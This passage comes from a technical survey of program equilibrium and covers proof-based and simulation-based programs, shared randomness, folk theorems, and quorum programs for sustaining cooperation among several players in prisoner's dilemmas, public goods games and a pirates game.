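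Duclaux and colleagues also refute a worked example in the 2022 paper, in which a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" plays against an unconditional cooperator. According to the 2022 paper, both programs cooperate, but the first program actually defects. Because its opponent never defects, the quoted statement is true exactly when the program doesn't cooperate. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem it does. Since experts can get such a simple two-player case wrong, informal arguments about larger groups deserve some caution.

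The bounded version of Payor's lemma so far exists only as a sketch in the discussion under Critch's post. The sketch assumes there is a short proof that x holds exactly when there is a long proof that, if x has a short proof, then x is true. The commenter claims that x then has a proof of medium length, but hadn't yet written out the calculations. Another comment proposes a version for two programs, also without a full proof, in which the length limit is slightly higher for the inner proof than for the outer one.

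The choice of length limits could matter a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues note that the system can prove that a proof search up to a fixed length fails, although this proof may be longer than the search's limit. If one member always defects, another member who searches long enough might therefore find a proof that no short proof of everyone's cooperation exists. That member would then cooperate with a defector, which is the problem that Payor's reply ruled out for proofs of unlimited length.

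### Probabilities instead of proofs

People and organisations rarely have proofs about each other, so a version of proof-based cooperation that works with probabilities would apply more widely. Löb's theorem doesn't adapt well to probabilities. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* explains that the theorem equates believing x with believing that one's belief in x is reliable, but someone can be confident that her forecasts are accurate and still think x is unlikely.

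Payor's lemma looks more promising. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Abram Demski reinterprets □x to mean that the probability of x is above a fixed level p. The second rule for □ then fails in general, because X → Y and X can each be likely without Y being likely. But if X → Y is certain, Y is at least as likely as X. The six-line proof requires only this weaker rule.

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, applies the idea to three agents with different thresholds. Each agent cooperates if her confidence that the group is trustworthy, in the sense of □E → E, passes her threshold. Kumar uses the highest threshold for the whole group, since passing it satisfies every member, and concludes that all three cooperate.

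That conclusion is in doubt because Kumar's argument treats having probability 1 as equivalent to having a proof. Demski objected in a comment that this is false in the logic Kumar uses. That logic must assign probability 1 to a sentence stating that its own probability is below 1, although the sentence is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and warning readers not to take it literally, while standing by some of the post's core intuitions. The wiki entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

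Critch and colleagues take a safer approach for two players, using programs that act at random but use ordinary proofs to establish facts about each other's probabilities. Each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If the search limit is large enough and q is at least 0.5, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% for q = 0.95.

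The guarantee that everyone cooperates weakens as the group grows. If each of n players cooperates with probability at least q, the chance that all of them do is at least 1 − n(1 − q). For ten players with q = 0.95, this lower bound is only 50%, or about 60% if the players randomize independently.

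## Simulating several programs without running forever

Simulation-based programs run the other programs and respond to the result, so they don't have to analyse anyone's code. This lets them cooperate with the player whose program always cooperates but is too complicated for a short proof that it does. Cooper and colleagues mention large neural networks as another case where simulation is possible but proofs may not be. However, simulation-based programs need some way to avoid running each other forever.

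### A chain that ends

Oesterheld's 2019 solution for two players is a program that occasionally acts without running anything:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.*

The number ε is the grounding probability. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) makes the coin toss explicit by giving each program a string of random bits as part of its input. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates at once if its first three bits are all 0.

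When two copies of the program meet, player 1's program usually runs player 2's, which usually runs player 1's again, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance ε of acting without running a simulation, so the chance of reaching k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ. This shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is (1 − ε)/ε simulations (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). With ε = 0.1, the average is 9, and only about one chain in 200 reaches 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so both players cooperate.

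The two programs don't have to be identical. They can have different comments and different values of ε, and the chain still ends even if only one program uses a positive value. Oesterheld also proves that the program cooperates with several kinds of proof-based program.

The equilibrium holds only if ε is not too large. In Oesterheld's prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and her partner gets 0. Defecting therefore raises a player's payoff by 1, and the other player's defection lowers it by 3. If she switches to a program that defects with probability q, the other program copies a defection with probability (1 − ε)q. Her program can't cooperate only when it is being simulated, because it receives the same opponent's code in both cases. Her net gain is q − 3(1 − ε)q, which is zero or negative as long as ε is at most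 2/3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The case where the program acts immediately, without simulating its opponent, corresponds to the first round. He converts other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, as long as they depend only on the opponent's last move.

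Like tit for tat, the program loses a little to an unconditional defector, because it cooperates a fraction ε of the time and so earns 1 − ε on average instead of 1. Lowering ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. Filan finds the extra back-and-forth wasteful, since a proof-based program has a fixed amount of work to do. Oesterheld largely agreed when Filan interviewed him, but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip straight to the result.

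### Why running two opponents fails

The obvious extension to three players is a program that cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other two programs and cooperates only if both cooperate. Each simulated program usually simulates two more, so the chain of simulations becomes a tree. A branch ends when a program cooperates immediately, but if ε is small, new branches appear faster than old ones end.

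Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely the tree is to stop growing. Let f(t) be the chance that it has at most t levels of simulation. A program that acts at once has none, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, either the program acts at once or both of its simulations must finish within t − 1 levels:

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)²

Suppose ε is below 1/2. If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). Since f(0) is below this bound, f(t) is at most ε/(1 − ε) for every t.

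With ε = 0.1, the first four values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and 0.1110, and the bound is 1/9, or about 11%. The program therefore has at least an 89% chance of running forever. The game has an outcome only if all three players' programs halt. They draw their random bits separately, so the chance that all three halt is at most about 1 in 700.

The same problem arises whenever a program starts more than one simulation on average. Cooper and colleagues show that such programs can't be certain to halt against each other, however the number of simulations is distributed. If the average is exactly one, the expected running time is still infinite. A program that simulates two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, so its expected running time is finite only if ε is above 1/2.

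Raising ε that far would stop the programs from deterring defection in the running example. A player who always defects gains 1. Each of the other two defects unless its program cooperates immediately, so she loses 2(1 − ε) on average, which is less than 1 when ε is above 1/2. The same problem arises with n players, where the average number of simulations and the permanent defector's expected loss are both (n − 1)(1 − ε). This number must be below 1 for the programs to finish in reasonable time, but at least 1 to deter her.

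The limit on simulations matters even with two players. Oesterheld's program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, although defecting would earn more. To exploit such an opponent safely, the program would have to check whether the opponent cooperates and whether she would still cooperate if it defected. Filan points out that these two checks again produce a growing tree of simulations.

### Copying one random player

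In some games, one simulation is enough for a whole group. For a three-player dilemma with the payoffs of the running example, Cooper and colleagues suggest a program that runs only one of the other players:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, pick one of the other players at random, run her program and copy its action.*

Each program starts at most one simulation, so the simulations again form a chain, now among three players. If all three submit this program, whichever program ends the chain cooperates, and so do all the others.

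Now suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that player 2 defects, which by symmetry is also the probability for player 3. Player 2's program runs player 1's with probability (1 − ε)/2 and copies a defection with probability q. It runs player 3's equally often and copies a defection with probability p. So

p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p

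and solving for p gives

p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains q on average from her own defections and loses 2p from the other players' defections, so she doesn't profit if 2(1 − ε) is at least 1 + ε. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. With ε = 0.1, a player who always defects makes each of the others defect about 82% of the time, and her payoff drops from 3 to about 2.36.

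Cooper and colleagues give the calculation for three players. The extension to n players that follows is an original calculation, not a published result. Player 2's program now picks player 1 with probability 1/(n − 1) and one of the n − 2 other copiers otherwise:

p = (1 − ε) × [q + (n − 2)p]/(n − 1)

This gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + (n − 2)ε). Player 1 doesn't profit if q is at most (n − 1)p, which works out as

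ε ≤ (n − 2)/(2n − 3).

For n = 3 this is 1/3 again, and it rises towards 1/2 as the group grows. The table also gives the effect of one permanent defector when ε = 0.1:

| Group size | Largest ε that sustains cooperation | Chance that each other player defects | Average number of others who defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 69% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 8% | 8.3 |

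The limit on ε loosens even though, in a group of 100, a copier picks the defector directly less than 1% of the time. More often, it picks someone who has copied her, or who has copied a copier. Most of a large group still cooperates. However large the group gets, the average number of others who defect stays below (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here. That is more than enough in the running example, where one retaliator cancels the gain from defecting. If each player's contribution mattered less to the others and deterrence took, say, twenty retaliators, the players would need a smaller ε and longer chains.

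Cooper and colleagues also mention a ring in which player 1 runs player 2, player 2 runs player 3 and player 3 runs player 1. If player 1 defects with probability q, player 3 defects in response with probability (1 − ε)q, and player 2 with probability (1 − ε)²q. Cooperation then holds for ε up to about 0.38, a slightly higher limit than with random copying.

The ring is easier to break, though. In a group of five with ε = 0.1, if the player who should be running player 1's program always cooperates instead, player 1 can defect and collect 6, because nobody else runs her program. With random copying, the three remaining copiers would each defect about 41% of the time if player 1 always defected. That would lower her payoff by about 1.2, more than the 1 she gains by defecting.

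Neither arrangement requires anyone to know who defected first. In the running example, a player punishes by defecting, which hurts every other player equally, including the original defector.

### A game in which one simulation is not enough

The three-player game with fines is different because player 1's punishment has to target the right player. Full cooperation gives everyone 6. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 if player 1 fines her (the fine goes to player 3) and another 3 if player 3 defects. Deterring her therefore takes both punishments at nearly full strength.

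Suppose player 1's program picks player 2 at random, runs her program and finds that it defects. Player 2's program may have defected unprovoked, or it may have run player 3's program, found a defection there, and defected to punish player 3, as it should. Player 1's program gets the same action in both cases. Fining player 2 in the second case would punish the wrong player and pay 3 to the one who started it.

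An example with ε = 0.1 shows the damage. Suppose player 1 runs each of the others 45% of the time and fines whomever she finds defecting, while players 2 and 3 run each other 90% of the time and copy what they find. If player 2 always defects, player 3 defects 90% of the time. Player 1 then fines player 2 45% of the time and player 3 40.5% of the time, so the fines nearly cancel out. Player 2 ends up with about 8.2 instead of 6.

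If player 1 runs player 2's program 90% of the time and never runs player 3's, she deters player 2, who would get 5.6 by always defecting. But player 3 can now defect freely. Player 2 responds by defecting, player 1 finds player 2 defecting and fines her, and player 3 receives the proceeds, ending up with about 10.7.

Cooper and colleagues show that no other choice of probabilities works either. Players 2 and 3 don't need to run player 1's program, since player 1's payoff doesn't depend on whom she fines. Let player 1 run player 2's program with probability a and player 3's with probability b, and let player 3 run player 2's program with probability r and defect if she finds a defection. Each program sometimes acts without running another, so r and a + b are both less than 1.

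If player 2 always defects, player 1 finds her defecting with probability a, and finds player 3 defecting with probability br. When player 1 fines whomever she finds defecting, player 2 loses 3(a − br) through fines, after subtracting what she receives when player 1 fines player 3. She loses another 3r through player 3's defections. To deter her, the total must be at least 5:

3(a − br) + 3r ≥ 5

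Because r is less than 1, this is possible only if a exceeds b by more than 2/3. By the same argument, deterring player 3 requires that b exceed a by more than 2/3, so the two conditions can't both hold.

Player 1 could instead fine the player she didn't find defecting, assuming that the defector she found was only punishing someone. That reverses the two conditions, but they still contradict each other. If she always fines the same player after any defection, the other one never pays a fine and loses at most 3 from defecting, which is less than the gain of 5. Choosing at random whom to fine doesn't help, because fines on players 2 and 3 offset each other.

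Cooperation also fails if only player 1 runs the other players' programs. This would remove the ambiguity, since she would know that any defection she found was unprovoked. But players 2 and 3 would no longer punish each other, and a single fine of 3 can't deter a gain of 5. Cooper and colleagues' later programs do sustain cooperation in this game, by running both other players' programs and controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive.

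## What shared randomness makes possible

A program that runs two others can run forever because each simulated program tosses its own coin to decide whether to stop. If all the programs shared the same coin tosses, every branch of simulations would stop at the same depth. Cooper and colleagues build on this idea to prove a folk theorem for groups of any size. When Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), they knew of no full folk theorem for more than two players that didn't depend on the exact wording of the programs.

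### Agreeing on a time step

Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and then does the following:

1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, act without running anyone.
3. Otherwise, run all n programs, including a copy of this one, on shortened versions of the list. Start with the version that lacks the first T numbers, then the one that lacks the first T − 1, and so on down to the one that lacks only the first.
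4. Collect the resulting actions into a history and choose an action by applying a fixed rule, called the policy, to that history.

For example, suppose that ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.80, 0.04. The fourth number is the first one below 0.1, so T = 3. Each program then goes through these rounds:

| List the programs receive | Their T | History they respond to | Their actions become |
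|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, … | 0 | none | step 1 |
| 0.80, 0.04, … | 1 | step 1 | step 2 |
| 0.35, 0.80, 0.04, … | 2 | steps 1 and 2 | step 3 |
| 0.62, 0.35, 0.80, 0.04, … | 3 | steps 1 to 3 | the real actions |

The programs in the second row compute step 1 themselves by running every program with the list of numbers that starts with 0.04. They get the same result as the first row because they use the same numbers. For the same reason, all n real programs end up with the same history.

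Each simulation removes at least one number from the front of the list, so T drops by at least one at every level. As in the two-player chain, T reaches k with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so T is finite and the process ends with probability 1. The programs still halt if they use different values of ε. They also halt if one player submits a different kind of program, provided that it makes finitely many simulations, doesn't run itself, and removes only a limited number of entries from the list at a time. Such a program can't skip over a long enough run of numbers below ε, and such a run eventually appears.

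### One round that works like many

A simulated program receives the remaining numbers on the list but no record of how many came before them, so it can't tell whether its action is real or part of another program's history. Similarly, players in a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε never know which round is the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real actions correspond to the last.

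The two games' payoffs also match, up to a factor of ε. The repeated game reaches round k with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻¹ and ends there with ε times that probability, so a player's expected payoff from the last round is ε times her expected total over all rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that the program game gives every player exactly this amount, even if one player submits some other program, as long as all the programs halt. Finding a profitable program therefore amounts to finding a profitable strategy in the repeated game, so any agreement that is stable in the repeated game is also stable in the program game.

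In the running example with three players, suppose the policy is to cooperate if everyone in the history cooperated and otherwise to defect. If a player's program first defects at the real step, she gains 1. If it first defects at an earlier step, the others defect in response, and she gets at most 2 instead of 3. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so she doesn't gain on average by defecting if ε is at most 1/2. For programs that copy one random player, the limit is 1/3.

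In general, programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than her minimax payoff, provided ε is small enough. This result doesn't cover some of Tennenholtz's agreements, such as the one with payoffs 4, 2 and 2 in the running example with three players, where two players get exactly their minimax payoff. It does cover the agreement with payoffs 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5, so free riding at the others' expense remains possible.

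The theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's in another respect, because the programs can coordinate. In the game where two players each fight or relinquish, player 1 could fight whenever T is even and player 2 whenever T is odd. With ε = 0.1, T is even about 53% of the time, so the players get about 5.3 and 4.7. A different order of turns can make the shares exactly equal.

The equilibrium also holds if a comment in a program's source code changes, which would break the agreement between programs that compare code. The history includes only a program's actions, so two programs that act the same way get the same treatment.

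### Private numbers and stored results

Each program also has a private list of random numbers, which punishers need when the harshest punishment is a random one. These private numbers could cause the programs to compute different histories instead of a shared one. Suppose player 2's program defects whenever its first private number is below 0.5. Players 1 and 3 can't access player 2's private numbers, so their programs each use their own when simulating player 2's program. One simulation may then result in defection and the other in cooperation, and player 2's real action may differ from either.

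Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the simulation return a blank instead of an action whenever the simulated program reads private random numbers. The test is whether the program reads these numbers, because no general method can determine whether its output depends on them. The policies treat an unexpected blank as a deviation and punish it, so players cannot hide a defection behind private randomness. Once punishment has begun, the punishers can randomise privately, because the history already shows who deviated first.

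The programs as described halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite. In the example with T = 3, each of the three real programs would set off 63 simulations. Raising T by one multiplies the number of simulations by about four, but each value of T is only 10% less likely than the one before, so the average number of simulations is infinite.

Most of this work is repetition, since only nine of the 63 simulations are different (three programs at each of three steps). If each program stores the result of every simulation and reuses it, it needs at most nT simulations, a bound that averages 27 for three players with ε = 0.1. The expected running time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the policy itself is quick to apply.

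### Where the shared numbers could come from

The players might be able to produce the shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could include a random string of bits, a seed, in her program. The programs would combine all the seeds and generate the list from the result. As in the jointly controlled lottery of Kalai and colleagues, no single player can bias the outcome as long as the others choose their seeds at random.

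But a finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a largest possible T. A program that recognised this step could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. If everyone expected that, the step before it would lose its deterrent too, and cooperation could unravel as it does in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, finding the largest T would take too much computation, but they leave the question to future work.

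Two related proposals rely on a shared device instead of a shared list. As Cooper and colleagues describe DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, the device has access to the number of levels of simulation above the program that consults it. It gives all programs at the same level the same answer about whether to stop. A program that doesn't stop simulates each opponent once, then either keeps to the agreement or punishes the deviator. One simulation of each opponent is enough because the programs output the probabilities with which they randomise, as well as their actions. Cooper and colleagues' programs observe only single actions, so they need a longer history to detect that someone is randomising in the wrong proportions.

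Kovarik and colleagues move the simulation out of the programs and into a device that simulates the whole interaction, shows the players the result and then lets them act. In a prisoner's dilemma, a single simulation does not produce cooperation, because players who have watched it know that their own choice is real, and they defect. The simulated players must therefore have access to the device too, as must the players in their simulations, and so on. At each level, the device has a small probability, say 1%, of not running a simulation, which ends the chain. A player who is asked to act then has only a 1% chance of being the real one, however many simulations she has watched.

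This setting is also equivalent to a repeated game and has a folk theorem for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs, very roughly, as a decentralised version of it. The players don't need to read each other's code, but someone must be able to run all of them in a convincing simulation. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a capable agent might detect the simulation by running a randomly chosen experiment.

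They also point out that agreements reached this way can be unfair. For example, one player might have to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. But a player would normally have to consent before handing a decision to an agent that the device can simulate. Kovarik and colleagues therefore expect players to use the device only when it leaves all of them better off than the ordinary equilibrium. If so, players would reject agreements like the one in the commons game where two players take nothing.

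### Three pirates without a shared list

Cooper and colleagues use a game between three pirates to show what is lost when each program has only a private list. The pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each of them cooperates, defects by trying to escape with too much of the gold, or hires a lawyer. Two lawyers together can enforce a fair split, but one alone can't stop a defector. The payoffs in gold pieces are:

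| What the pirates do | What they get |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer and two cooperate | 9 for the lawyer's client, 10 for each of the others |
| At least two hire lawyers | 9 each |
| One defects and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for the defector, nothing for the others |
| Two defect | 14 for each defector, nothing for the third pirate |
| All three defect | 14 each for pirates 1 and 2, nothing for pirate 3 |

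With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation by hiring lawyers after any deviation. A pirate gains at most 4 if her first deviation comes at the real step, and loses at least 1 if it comes earlier. Deviating doesn't pay as long as 4ε is at most 1 − ε, so ε can be as high as 1/5. (Pirates 1 and 2 could still both profit by defecting together.)

Now suppose each program has its own list and passes shortened copies of it to the programs it simulates. The programs still halt with probability 1, and storing results still keeps the expected running time finite. But each program uses a history based on its own numbers, so pirate 2's program may find a defection when pirate 3's doesn't.

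Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that looks at the number just after the one that ended the count and defects if that number is below 3/4. Every shortened list contains that number, so within one observer's history she either defects at every step or never does. Each observer therefore finds a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other observer and of pirate 1's actual action.

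If the other two respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, they both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 9 when they do. The rest of the time, she gets 14 when she defects and 10 when she doesn't, an average of 13. Her overall average is therefore at least 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10¾.

If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 in the three quarters of cases where she defects, and she gets 10 when all three cooperate, which has a probability of at least 1/64. Her expected payoff is then at least 10 21/32. No mixture of the two responses can push it lower, and she would get only 10 by cooperating. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

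The same trick fails when the pirates share a list of random numbers. The other two then see the same history, so they both hire lawyers whenever pirate 1 defects, except when T is 0 and they have no history to respond to. With ε = 0.1, pirate 1 would get about 9.6. Tennenholtz's code-comparing programs sustain full cooperation here without any shared numbers, since comparing the texts detects any change.

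### Every simulating program has a depth

Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs can achieve full cooperation among the pirates if the programs use each other's code only by running it, whatever random numbers they use. The proof excludes programs that punish by never halting.

The depth of such a program is the number of levels of simulation it triggers on a given list of random numbers. A player can submit a new program that computes the depth of her old one, copies the old one's action if the depth is below some number t, and otherwise deviates. If another player's program has depth t or less, every simulation inside it has a depth below t and produces the old behaviour, so the program cannot detect the deviation.

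In the pirates game, let t be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose she defects at that depth and beyond. The others have to hire lawyers to punish her, because if they only defect, she still gets 14 at least three quarters of the time, or 10½ on average. Suppose pirate 3 always notices, and pirate 2 notices with probability s. If pirate 1 defects with probability p, she gains 4p(1 − s) from the cases pirate 2 misses and loses s from those he catches. To deter her, s must be at least 4p/(4p + 1), which is at least 3/4 when p is at least 3/4.

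So pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 and beyond, and by the same calculation pirate 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 at least that often. This contradicts the choice of t as the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least three quarters of the time.

Some outcomes do become possible when programs simulate in other ways. In one two-player game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and either returns $4 or keeps all $6. If player 2 keeps all $6 a quarter of the time, and player 1 catches this with the same probability and keeps the $3, player 2's average rises from $2 to $2.25. Player 1 can prevent this by simulating player 2's program twice on independent random numbers and sending the money only if it returns $4 both times. The simulations halt because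 player 2's program does not have to simulate anyone.

Another way is to give the players different patterns of depth. Cooper and colleagues describe a game between a government, which is tempted to become a dictatorship, and 99 citizens, who are tempted to evade taxes. To catch a deviating government, the citizens often need to look deeper than it does, but to catch a deviating citizen, the government rarely needs to look deeper than the citizens. Programs that stop with a fixed probability at each level can't meet both conditions, but both can be met if the government acts at once 80% of the time and the citizens almost always go exactly one level deep. This removes the known obstacle to an equilibrium in which the government stays democratic and everyone pays their taxes, but it doesn't prove that suitable programs exist.

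Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness. They sketch a more general program that takes several samples of early steps and conjecture what it could achieve. Later work on related questions hasn't settled this. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation*, examine games in which one player simulates another who can randomise unpredictably. They find that simulating only the other player's probabilities never helps if her action can depend on the simulator's. Duclaux and colleagues focus on proofs, partly because simple forms of mutual simulation can run forever.

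### When payoffs simply add up

The pirates' lawyers are effective only if two of them appear together, and players with separate lists can't rely on that happening. If a player deviates with a small probability q, each of the others notices with probability about q, but the chance that two particular players both notice is about q². With separate lists, a punishment therefore deters rare deviations only if it hurts even when a single player carries it out.

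This is no obstacle in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. Expected payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which actions coincide. Private lists change only which actions coincide, so the link with the repeated game still holds. Cooper and colleagues prove that the full folk theorem holds for these games, so programs can sustain every feasible payoff profile that gives each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, without any shared randomness.

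The running example is separable, because every cooperator adds 1 to each player's payoff and a defector adds 2 to her own. Linear public goods games are too, since each unit a player contributes returns m to every player, whatever the others give. An n-player prisoner's dilemma is separable only if each additional cooperator adds the same amount to a player's payoff, whether she cooperates or defects and however many others cooperate. Threshold public goods games aren't separable. Neither are commons games, where the value of what one player takes depends on the total taken.

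In the running example, a player who always defects gains 1 and makes each of the others defect with probability 1 − ε. Cooperation is therefore stable if (n − 1)(1 − ε) is at least 1. The programs that simulated everyone with separate coins had to meet the same condition, but when they met it, they did not finish in reasonable time. With shared randomness, the programs can do both, and for three players ε can again be as high as 1/2.

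The three-player game with fines, in which every program limited to one simulation failed, is also separable. Player 1 takes nothing while the history shows only cooperation, and otherwise fines whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until they see a defection and then defect. If player 2 always defects, the history shows her defecting at step 1 and player 3 not until step 2, so player 1 fines player 2.

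Suppose player 2 defects with probability q. Each of the other two notices with probability at least (1 − ε)q. On average, she gains 5q from defecting, and loses at least 3(1 − ε)q through fines and another 3(1 − ε)q through player 3's defections. The fine and player 3's defection may well happen in different cases, but each lowers her payoff by 3 whenever it happens, so the losses add. She doesn't benefit from defecting if 6(1 − ε) is at least 5, that is, if ε is at most 1/6. With ε = 0.1, a player who always defects gets 5.6 instead of 6.

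Cooper and colleagues' reasoning shows what goes wrong in a threshold public goods game, though they don't work through one. Suppose five players each pay 1 or nothing, and everyone receives 2 if at least three pay. The players agree that all five will pay, perhaps as insurance against mistakes, so each ends up with 1. With a shared list, the others can all stop paying once they see a deviation. The deviator then gets nothing, which deters her if ε is at most 1/2.

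With private lists, a player can withhold her payment 10% of the time and save 0.1 on average. The group loses the benefit only if at least three of the five fail to pay at once. The chance of that is below 1%, because each other player notices at most 10% of the time. Her payoff rises to about 1.08.

The group could instead name three permanent payers. This needs no punishment, because each payer would lose the benefit by stopping, but the other two players would free ride. Taking turns would be fairer and would give everyone 1.4 on average. The programs can use T to determine whose turn it is if they share a list. With private lists, they would arrive at different values of T, and too few players might pay.

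## Programs that require a quorum

A unanimity program cooperates only if everyone else does, so a single member can stop a whole group from cooperating. This happened in an earlier group of five because one player's code was too complicated for the others to prove that she always cooperates. A quorum program cooperates if it proves that at least a stated number of the others cooperate, and otherwise defects. If the other four players in that group use quorum programs that require three others to cooperate, they can count on one another without proving anything about the fifth. She cooperates too, so everyone gets 5, whereas with unanimity programs she got 1 and the others got 3.

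A program that requires no others cooperates unconditionally, and one that requires all n − 1 others is a unanimity program. A program that requires n others always defects because there are only n − 1.

### Several outcomes can fit the same programs

An outcome is self-consistent if every player whose requirement is met cooperates and every other player defects. If five players each require three other cooperators, the only self-consistent outcomes are full cooperation, where each player has four other cooperators, and full defection, where each has none. An outcome with four cooperators isn't self-consistent, because the fifth player's requirement is met but she defects.

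This ambiguity arises only when the players' conditions refer to each other in a circle. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditioning on other players' actions back to Thomas Schelling in 1956, and describes the "metagames" that Nigel Howard studied in 1971, where only one player at a time could respond to the other's action. When conditions run in one direction like this, only one outcome is possible.

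In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) let all players commit to reactions to one another's actions. Some combinations of reactions are not consistent with any outcome, for example if player 1 copies player 2 while player 2 does the opposite of player 1. Quorum programs avoid this problem because an extra cooperator never makes anyone else stop cooperating. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, such reactions are always consistent with at least one outcome.

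When several outcomes are consistent with the commitments, Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges the commitments by the outcome she likes best. They count the commitments as an equilibrium only if one outcome is best for everybody. In the running example, the self-consistent outcome with the most cooperators is always best for everybody. A player who defects in a smaller outcome and cooperates in a larger one gives up the 2 she received for defecting. But the smaller outcome had too few cooperators to meet her requirement, so at least one other player also switches to cooperating. Together they add at least 2 to her payoff, so she is no worse off.

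### Which outcome the programs reach

Even if everyone prefers the largest outcome, the programs still have to reach it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's method looks for self-consistent outcomes. Barasz and colleagues criticise it because there are often several such outcomes or none, so the method doesn't determine what the programs do. Proof-based programs such as FairBot don't have this problem. Two FairBots cooperate by Löb's theorem, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent.

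The same reasoning works for quorum programs in larger groups. Barasz and colleagues leave games with more than two players as an open problem, and the argument here is original. Take any set of players whose quorums would all be met if everyone in the set cooperated. Suppose there is a proof that everyone in the set cooperates. Each member's program can then prove that enough others cooperate, so it cooperates. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they all cooperate.

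Every such set therefore cooperates, including the largest one. No one outside the largest set cooperates, because a sound proof system never proves that a player has a quorum when she doesn't. Proof-based quorum programs reach the self-consistent outcome with the most cooperators. If they instead cooperated unless they could prove they lacked a quorum, they would reach the one with the fewest. For example, five players who each need three others would all defect.

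The result for simulating programs depends on what they do when they act without simulating any other program. The following cases, also derived here, use the programs with a shared random list that Cooper and colleagues devised. Suppose that at each step after the first, a program cooperates if at least three others cooperated at the previous step. Five such programs cooperate at every step if they all cooperate at the first, and never cooperate if they all defect at the first.

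The programs might also start with different actions. If four cooperate at first, each of them counts three other cooperators and the fifth counts four, so everyone cooperates from then on. If only three cooperate at first, each of them counts two others and stops cooperating, while the other two programs count three cooperators and start. At the next step, no program counts more than two, and cooperation ends for good. For cooperation to last, programmers who agree on a quorum therefore also need to agree to cooperate at first, or at least four of the five must choose to do so.

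### One impossible demand

Suppose that five players need 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5 others. The last player can never be satisfied, because there are only four others. Evaluating the proof-based programs by rank shows how her demand affects the rest:

| Rank | Needs 1 | Needs 1 | Needs 3 | Needs 4 | Needs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | C | C | D |
| 2 | C | C | C | D | D |
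| 3 and later | C | C | D | D | D |

At rank 0 every provability claim counts as true, even an impossible one, so everyone cooperates. The last player defects at rank 1, which leaves the fourth with only three other cooperators. The fourth then defects, which leaves the third with only two, so the third defects as well. The first two players still have each other, so they keep cooperating. In the running example they get 2 each, no more than if everyone had defected, and the three defectors get 4 each.

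If the last player had needed four others instead of five, all five would have cooperated and received 5 each. Programs that use simulation and cooperate at the first step go through the same sequence, with T in place of the rank. With ε = 0.1, these programs reach the last row about 73% of the time.

Sociologists have studied similar cascades in crowds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter considered decisions such as whether to join a riot, and defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. He stressed that a very small change in people's preferences can greatly change the outcome. Macy and Evtushenko explain in *Threshold Models Revised* that his model shifted attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. The quorum programs show why the distribution matters. The players in the cascade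 need an average of 2.8 others to cooperate, and only two of the players cooperate. Five players who each need three others have a higher average, yet all of them cooperate.

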